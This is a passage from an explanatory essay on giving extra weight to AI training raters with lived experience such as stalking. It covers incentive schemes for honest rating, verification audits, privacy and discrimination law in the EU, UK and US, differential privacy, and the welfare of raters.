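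Simply paying raters who agree with each other doesn't work. Suppose 30% of raters prefer answer B to answer A, and a rater who prefers B has a 45% chance of being paired with someone who agrees. She would match her partner 45% of the time by being honest and 55% of the time by choosing A. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, fixes this by using her choice to forecast her partner's. If she chooses B, the developer forecasts a 45% chance that her partner will choose B. If she chooses A, the developer lowers that forecast to 24%, the figure for raters who prefer A. Her pay depends on the forecast's accuracy, so she does best by choosing B, which produces the correct forecast. The developer has to know these percentages in advance, and raters can cheat by agreeing to give the same answer every time.

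Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, doesn't require the developer to know the percentages. As with the surprisingly popular rule, raters choose an answer and predict how others will choose. The score for choosing an answer is

ln(actual share who chose it / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric one. Raters also earn points for accurate predictions. An answer therefore scores well if it is more common than people predicted. People who hold an opinion usually expect it to be more common than other people do, so each of them expects her honest answer to score best.

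In the earlier harassment example, raters who preferred A predicted that 90% would choose A, and those who preferred B predicted that 75% would. If raters know both groups' predictions, the table shows the score each kind of rater would expect.

| Rater's real preference | Expected score for choosing A | Expected score for choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | −0.09 |
| B | −0.14 | 0.69 |

Both raters do better by being honest, including the one who knows she is in the minority. This could help with survivors who would otherwise give the answer they think the developer wants. But it would not stop a campaigner who cares more about changing the model than about a small bonus. The bonus also rewards only honest opinions, so someone who falsely claimed to have been stalked would still earn all of it if she gave her sincere view of every answer.

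### More weight for stronger proof

A developer can give raters more weight the stronger their proof is, since no check is reliable enough to justify a large weight for everyone who passes it. Suppose tests on known outcomes show that genuine survivors deserve a weight of five. Each rater's weight could then be 1 + 4g, where g is the share of people with the same level of proof who are genuine, or one if g is below half.

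| Proof | Example share genuine | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Said yes on a questionnaire that hid which answers mattered | 40% | 1, but the rater receives more questions on the subject |
| Also gave consistent answers and passed a hidden knowledge test | 75% | 4 |
| Also had a document, an organisation that vouched for her, or a successful interview | 95% | 4.8 |

Most of the gain comes at the middle level, so few raters would need to provide documents or be interviewed. If AI makes the knowledge test useless, everyone at the middle level returns to a weight of one, and only stronger proof raises a rater's weight. Pay should be the same at every level, since higher pay would attract more impostors. The developer can publish the weights and the kinds of proof it accepts while keeping the test questions secret. Where seed questions can set the weights, the developer doesn't need proof of experience.

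The percentages in the table are invented, and an audit would have to supply real ones. To estimate how many false claims the scheme attracts, the developer could ask half of its new raters about their experiences before they learn that the answer might matter, and the other half afterwards. If 2% of the first group and 5% of the second claim the experience, roughly three in five of the second group's claims are false. About 600 people in each group would give the developer an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. Some people who have had the experience may disclose it only once they see a reason to, which would make the estimate of false claims too high.

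The developer should also hire people who have never been stalked to try to pass the checks using the best AI models available. If 40 out of 200 got through, the true pass rate for such people would probably be between 15% and 26%. Partner organisations could send genuine survivors through the same process, including some with no police report, to find out how many it turns away. The questions would need to change each time, or the audit would leak the answers.

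The audit also has to check whether the proof improves the ratings. An experiment like the earlier one on harassment could compare raters at each level of proof. If raters with documents judge no better than those who only filled in the questionnaire, the developer should stop asking for documents. The developer should repeat the audit whenever it raises the weights, because a larger weight gives impostors more reason to try. It should also repeat the audit whenever a much better AI model comes out.

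## What asking about experience costs raters: privacy, discrimination law and burden

All of these checks require raters to reveal something about their lives, and people often want to hide the experiences that developers most want to hear about. A man who could judge answers about living with HIV has to tell someone that he has it. A woman who knows how asylum claims go wrong may have no secure right to stay in the country. Developers need these raters partly because people rarely discuss such situations, so other raters know little about them.

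A leak could get the man fired or the woman deported. If a rater has been stalked by a former partner, leaking even the name of the company she rates for could endanger her, because it might help the partner find her.

### Identifying a rater without her name

Removing names from data protects people less than it seems to. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008), Narayanan and Shmatikov examined film ratings that Netflix had published, without names, from about 500,000 subscribers. Someone who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings, and their dates to within two weeks, could identify that subscriber's record 99% of the time, even if two of the ratings were wrong.

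Raters' annotations could be used to identify them in a similar way. Goyal and colleagues published every individual annotation from their study so that others could compare the rater pools. An outsider has less to match these against, since people post film reviews under their own names but rarely post their ratings of other people's comments. A vendor that had the same rater's work from another project might have plenty of data to match.

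Raters in small groups are especially easy to identify. Suppose the developer also records gender, age and region for the earlier pool of 1,000 raters, 30 of whom have been stalked. Two genders, six age bands and ten regions make 120 combinations. If raters are spread evenly, about eight share each combination, but around 78% of the 30 would be the only stalking victim with their combination. Someone who knew that a woman was in the group, such as a friend who joined through the same charity, could then use her age and region to find all her ratings and whatever else she had disclosed.

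### Can a paid rater consent freely?

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing data about people's health, sex life, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and a few other sensitive matters unless an exception applies. Poverty, migration status and having been stalked aren't on the list, but details about these experiences often are. For example, a woman who says that a former girlfriend stalked her has revealed her sexual orientation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that Article 9 also covers data that reveal such facts indirectly.

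The most obvious exception is the rater's explicit consent, which the British version of the law also allows (*Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*). The rules are stricter for criminal records, which a company can process under Article 10 of the GDPR only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it. A developer who wants former prisoners to judge answers about finding work after prison therefore can't rely on their consent alone.

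Consent counts only if people give it freely, which is doubtful when the company asking for it also pays them. According to danovky.cz, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, considers employees' consent very problematic and suitable only in exceptional cases. Many raters are contractors rather than employees, but those who depend on the company for more work have much the same reason to agree.

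The board's draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* say that money that replaces lost earnings would not normally make consent less free, but that money that forms a significant part of someone's regular income is more likely to. They also give unemployed people as an example of those who may have too little power to refuse, and tell researchers not to rely on consent when in doubt. A company training a commercial chatbot may not count as doing scientific research, but the reasoning about payment seems to apply to it at least as well.

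By that standard, a patient who spends two paid afternoons rating answers about chemotherapy can probably consent. It is much less clear that a full-time rater can if her vendor offers extra shifts to people who have had cancer. A developer can make consent more credible by asking about experience separately from the job offer and making sure that raters lose nothing by refusing to answer. That is possible if experience changes only how much a rating counts, but not if it brings more paid work, because raters who refuse would miss out on that work.

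### The exception for correcting bias

Developers in the EU may sometimes be able to use sensitive data without consent. Article 10(5) of the AI Act let providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, use such data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that paragraph with Article 4a, which also covers other AI systems and models. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the change entered into force on 27 July 2026.

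For a chatbot, the developer must show that using the data is strictly necessary to deal with bias that is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. It can use the data only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate. It must pseudonymise the data where possible, control who sees them, keep them from other parties and record why it needed them. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

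A developer could plausibly use Article 4a to check whether its reward model favours answers that demean disabled people. The article is poorly suited to giving patients' ratings permanent extra weight because they know more about side effects. That weighting is meant to improve advice rather than correct a bias that affects people's rights, and making it permanent conflicts with the duty to delete the data. The ban on sharing the data could also cause difficulties if a vendor collects it for the developer. Because the article is only a few months old, regulators might interpret it more broadly.

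Proposed changes to the GDPR would probably not help. A Council of the EU paper describes an exception for sensitive data that remain in AI development even though the developer did not aim to process any, but a developer who asks raters about their health does aim to process such data. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October and that the European Parliament will probably settle its own in February 2027, so the text could still change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states also want to keep the existing definition of personal data. The Commission had proposed a narrower one, which might have made it easier to treat pseudonymised ratings as outside the GDPR.

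### Choosing people by trait

Goyal's vendor assigned paid raters to pools by race and sexual orientation. An American company that did this today would take a considerable legal risk. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on traits such as race and sex. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's *What to Do If You Experience Discrimination Related to DEI at Work* (2026), the law covers job applicants as well as employees and protects every racial group equally.

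An employer can sometimes require a worker to be of a particular sex or religion, but Dorsey's *EEOC DOJ Outline Unlawful DEI Discrimination* notes that this exception doesn't extend to race or colour. The EEOC also rejects a general business interest in diversity as a justification, according to Mondaq's *EEOC and Department of Justice Issue Technical Assistance on DEI*. Title VII generally doesn't cover independent contractors, but an 1866 law bans racial discrimination in contracts, including theirs.

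The legal risk depends partly on how the developer applies the extra weight. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee challenging a transfer only has to show "some harm" to the terms or conditions of the job. A rater who gets fewer paid tasks because of his race could probably show that. Harm is harder to show if the developer gives his comparisons less weight in the loss but doesn't change his pay or hours.

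Disability has different rules. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, people without a disability can't sue an employer for preferring someone who has one. But employers generally can't ask applicants about disabilities before making a job offer, and they can ask existing staff only for job-related reasons. A developer might therefore be free to prefer disabled raters but have to rely on them to volunteer that they are disabled.

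Britain's Equality Act 2010 also lets employers treat disabled people more favourably and restricts health questions before a job offer. It covers many freelancers who have to do the work themselves. Unlike American law, it lets employers require someone of a particular race if the work calls for it and the requirement is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. This exception might cover recruiting a few Black raters to judge whether an answer about racism sounds dismissive, but the developer would have to explain why a less exclusive method would not work.

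### Choosing people by experience

Asking raters "Have people abused you because of your race?" is legally different from asking "Are you Black?", because people of any race might answer yes to the first question. The difference disappears if an experience matches a protected trait exactly. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords held that a council had directly discriminated by sex when it let people swim free once they reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, although the rule mentioned only pensions. A requirement that raters have given birth would have much the same problem.

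The developer's motive matters too. A July 2025 memorandum from the US Justice Department, written for organisations that receive federal money, lists "lived experience" among the requirements that can serve as proxies for protected traits. Mondaq's *DOJ Issues Additional Guidance Concerning Unlawful Discrimination to Recipients of Federal Funding* quotes the memorandum as saying that such a requirement is unlawful if an organisation designs or applies it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals based on protected characteristics". DLA Piper's *DOJ memo provides guidance on prohibited discrimination practices for federal contractors* (2025) notes that the memorandum isn't legally binding, and civil rights groups quoted in Advancing Justice – AAJC's *What You Need to Know* (2025) add that courts have the final say. But a developer who asks about racial abuse only because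 it can't ask about race would have a weak case in any court.

A requirement can be indirect discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate impact, even if the employer doesn't intend to discriminate. Suppose 20% of women and 8% of men have been stalked, and a company hires only stalking victims. Men then qualify at 40% of the rate women do. American agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that treats any ratio below 80% as evidence of disparate impact. A 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but workers can still sue.

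An American employer would then have to show that the requirement is related to the job and necessary for the business, and a British one that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Both would need evidence that stalking victims judge these answers better, which the developer should want anyway before giving them extra weight. They might also have to explain why they didn't test everyone's judgement instead, since a test would let in caseworkers of either sex who had never been stalked.

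Developers who sell to the American government also have to consider neutrality rules. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. It covers models' outputs and doesn't mention raters or their weights. Giving stalking victims more weight on whether advice is dangerous shouldn't conflict with the order, since the aim is accuracy. But giving one racial group more weight on questions about affirmative action could, because the order is meant to stop developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers.

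### What safeguards can do

The simplest protection is for the developer never to learn who the raters are. In Goyal's study, an outside company recruited the raters, kept their identities and gave the researchers only pseudonymised annotations. The data remain personal data for the company, which holds the key linking them to names and could expose raters if it is careless. The EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) that such data are personal data for a recipient without the key only if that recipient could reasonably identify the people. A developer that also knows each rater's age band and region might be able to, especially in a small group.

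Weights can also reveal raters' experiences to the developer, even if the vendor withholds their answers. If only stalking victims have a weight of five on questions about stalking, anyone who sees the weights can tell which raters are victims. The vendor could avoid this by training the reward model itself and giving the developer only the finished model, but the developer would then have to trust work it couldn't inspect.

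A developer can also delete the records linking raters to their experiences once it has trained the model. This works for a single training run but not for jury learning, which models each rater separately and needs those records for as long as an operator wants to choose new juries.

Broad categories also offer some protection. If the developer records only that someone has been harassed or stalked, and 300 of the 1,000 raters fit that description, the share whose combination of gender, age band and region is unique in the group falls from 78% to about 8%. But the developer can no longer tell which of the 300 know about stalking.

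Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from published results. A method of publishing satisfies it with privacy parameter ε if, whatever one person's data are changed to, the probability of any result changes by at most a factor of e^ε:

P(result with her data) ≤ e^ε × P(result with different data in their place)

When ε is 1, that factor is 2.72. Someone who thought a rater equally likely to have approved or disapproved of an answer could be at most 73% sure which it was after seeing the group's average.

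The developer achieves this by adding random noise to the average. If n people each give a score between 0 and 1, one person can move the average by at most 1/n. The noise usually follows a Laplace distribution, and its standard deviation then has to be √2/(n × ε). The table compares this standard deviation with the sampling error when half of a group's scores are 0 and half are 1.

| People in the group | Sampling error | Privacy noise, ε = 1 | Both combined |
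|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.03 |

Adding noise to protect privacy reduces precision only slightly for a group of 30 people, but it makes an already poor estimate nearly useless for a group of five. Giving some raters extra weight requires more noise, because a heavily weighted rater can move the overall average further. If each of the 30 has ten times the weight of other raters in the pool of 1,000, the weighted average of the whole pool needs nearly eight times as much noise as an unweighted one.

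These figures are for publishing a single average. If the developer publishes the group's average for 100 different answers and wants a total ε of 1, each average must have an ε of 0.01, and the noise for 30 people has a standard deviation of 4.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Looser versions of the guarantee need less noise, but still too much to be useful here. Differential privacy therefore suits an occasional audit figure, such as the share of survivors who thought a set of answers blamed the user, but not the release of a small group's verdict on every answer.

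Developers can instead add noise while training the model. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) found that this reduces accuracy most for under-represented groups, the groups the extra weight was supposed to help.

### What the work does to people

Privacy measures can't protect raters from the material itself. In the earlier routing example, 1,000 of 50,000 comparisons concerned stalking, and each rater labelled 50. With random assignment, a rater who had been stalked would see about one comparison on the subject. If the developer sent all 1,000 to the 30 raters who had been stalked, each would see about 33, so about two thirds of her work would concern something that may still frighten her.

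Perrigo (2023) reported in *Time* that Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI took home less than $2 an hour, and that one had recurring visions after reading a graphic passage. These workers were not chosen for having suffered similar abuse, and the material could be harder to read for people who have.

Goyal and colleagues tried to limit the harm. They used a toxicity classifier to keep the share of probably toxic comments to 30%, offered raters a chatroom where they could support each other, and told them that they had been assigned to a pool based on their identity. A similar 30% cap on stalking questions would limit each of the 30 raters to 15, so together they could cover 450 of the 1,000. The other 550 would have to go to people without the experience, unless the developer recruited more people who had it. The vendor assured the researchers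 that it paid at least the local minimum wage, which seems low for reading abuse aimed at people like yourself.

Asking raters for reasons adds another burden. Nora Berenstain's *Epistemic Exploitation* (2016) describes how privileged people expect marginalised people to educate them about oppression. The work is usually unpaid and emotionally tiring, and the people who ask often doubt the answers. Someone who refuses may seem hostile or seem to confirm that there was nothing to explain. A rater who has to prove that she was stalked, relive it in an interview and then justify her choice between two answers could reasonably feel exploited in this way, even though she is paid for some of it.

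Paying raters per item can hide unpaid work. A rater who earns 50p for a two-minute comparison makes £15 an hour. If the developer also asks for her reasons, which take another three minutes to write, and doesn't raise the payment, she makes £6 an hour. Some participants in the study of reflexive annotating found writing such explanations upsetting as well as slow.

Raters may also feel pressure to disclose things they would rather keep private. A man who has told nobody about his depression may mention it once he sees that colleagues with a diagnosis get more work. If he is then sent questions about depression, anyone who sees his screen may guess why.

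Asking about experience may also lead the developer to see a rater only in terms of that experience. A woman who has been stalked may also be a nurse and a good judge of prose, and she may be tired of talking about stalking. If her vendor sends her only tasks about stalking, her past has limited her working life again. Mixing in other tasks would help, as would letting her choose how many questions about stalking she sees.

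### People who want to be asked

None of this justifies deciding for people that they are too fragile to take part. Many patients and survivors have campaigned for a say, and if a developer never asks, other people decide what a chatbot tells someone in their position. *Does it hurt to ask?* (2015), by Jaffe, DiLillo and colleagues, combined results from 70 samples of participants in trauma research. Participants reported some distress, more so if they had experienced trauma, but generally found taking part worthwhile and did not regret it. Most such studies are brief, though, so the results may not apply to someone who rates answers about abuse every working day for months.

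Developers can reasonably invite people with relevant experience if refusing is easy. Paying everyone the same hourly rate, including for time spent on explanations, breaks and verification, would remove the incentive to rush through upsetting items. It would also avoid offering extra pay for disclosure, which could pressure raters to disclose. A rate high enough for the hardest material would cost more, but developers would need it only for projects that include such material.

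Raters should be able to skip any item without giving a reason or losing pay. They should also be able to withdraw the information about their experience and keep the job, though their later ratings would return to ordinary weight. Article 7 of the GDPR requires companies to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, but the company must stop using the data, and must erase them unless it has another legal ground for keeping them. The GDPR doesn't specify what happens to a reward model already trained on the data, so the developer should tell raters before they start whether it will retrain the model or only leave their data out of the next one.

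A real right to withdraw can also change the ratings. If the raters most distressed by stalking questions leave first, those who remain may be less likely to notice that an answer would frighten a user. The developer could check for this by comparing the earlier ratings of people who left with those of people who stayed, but only for raters who let it keep their data.
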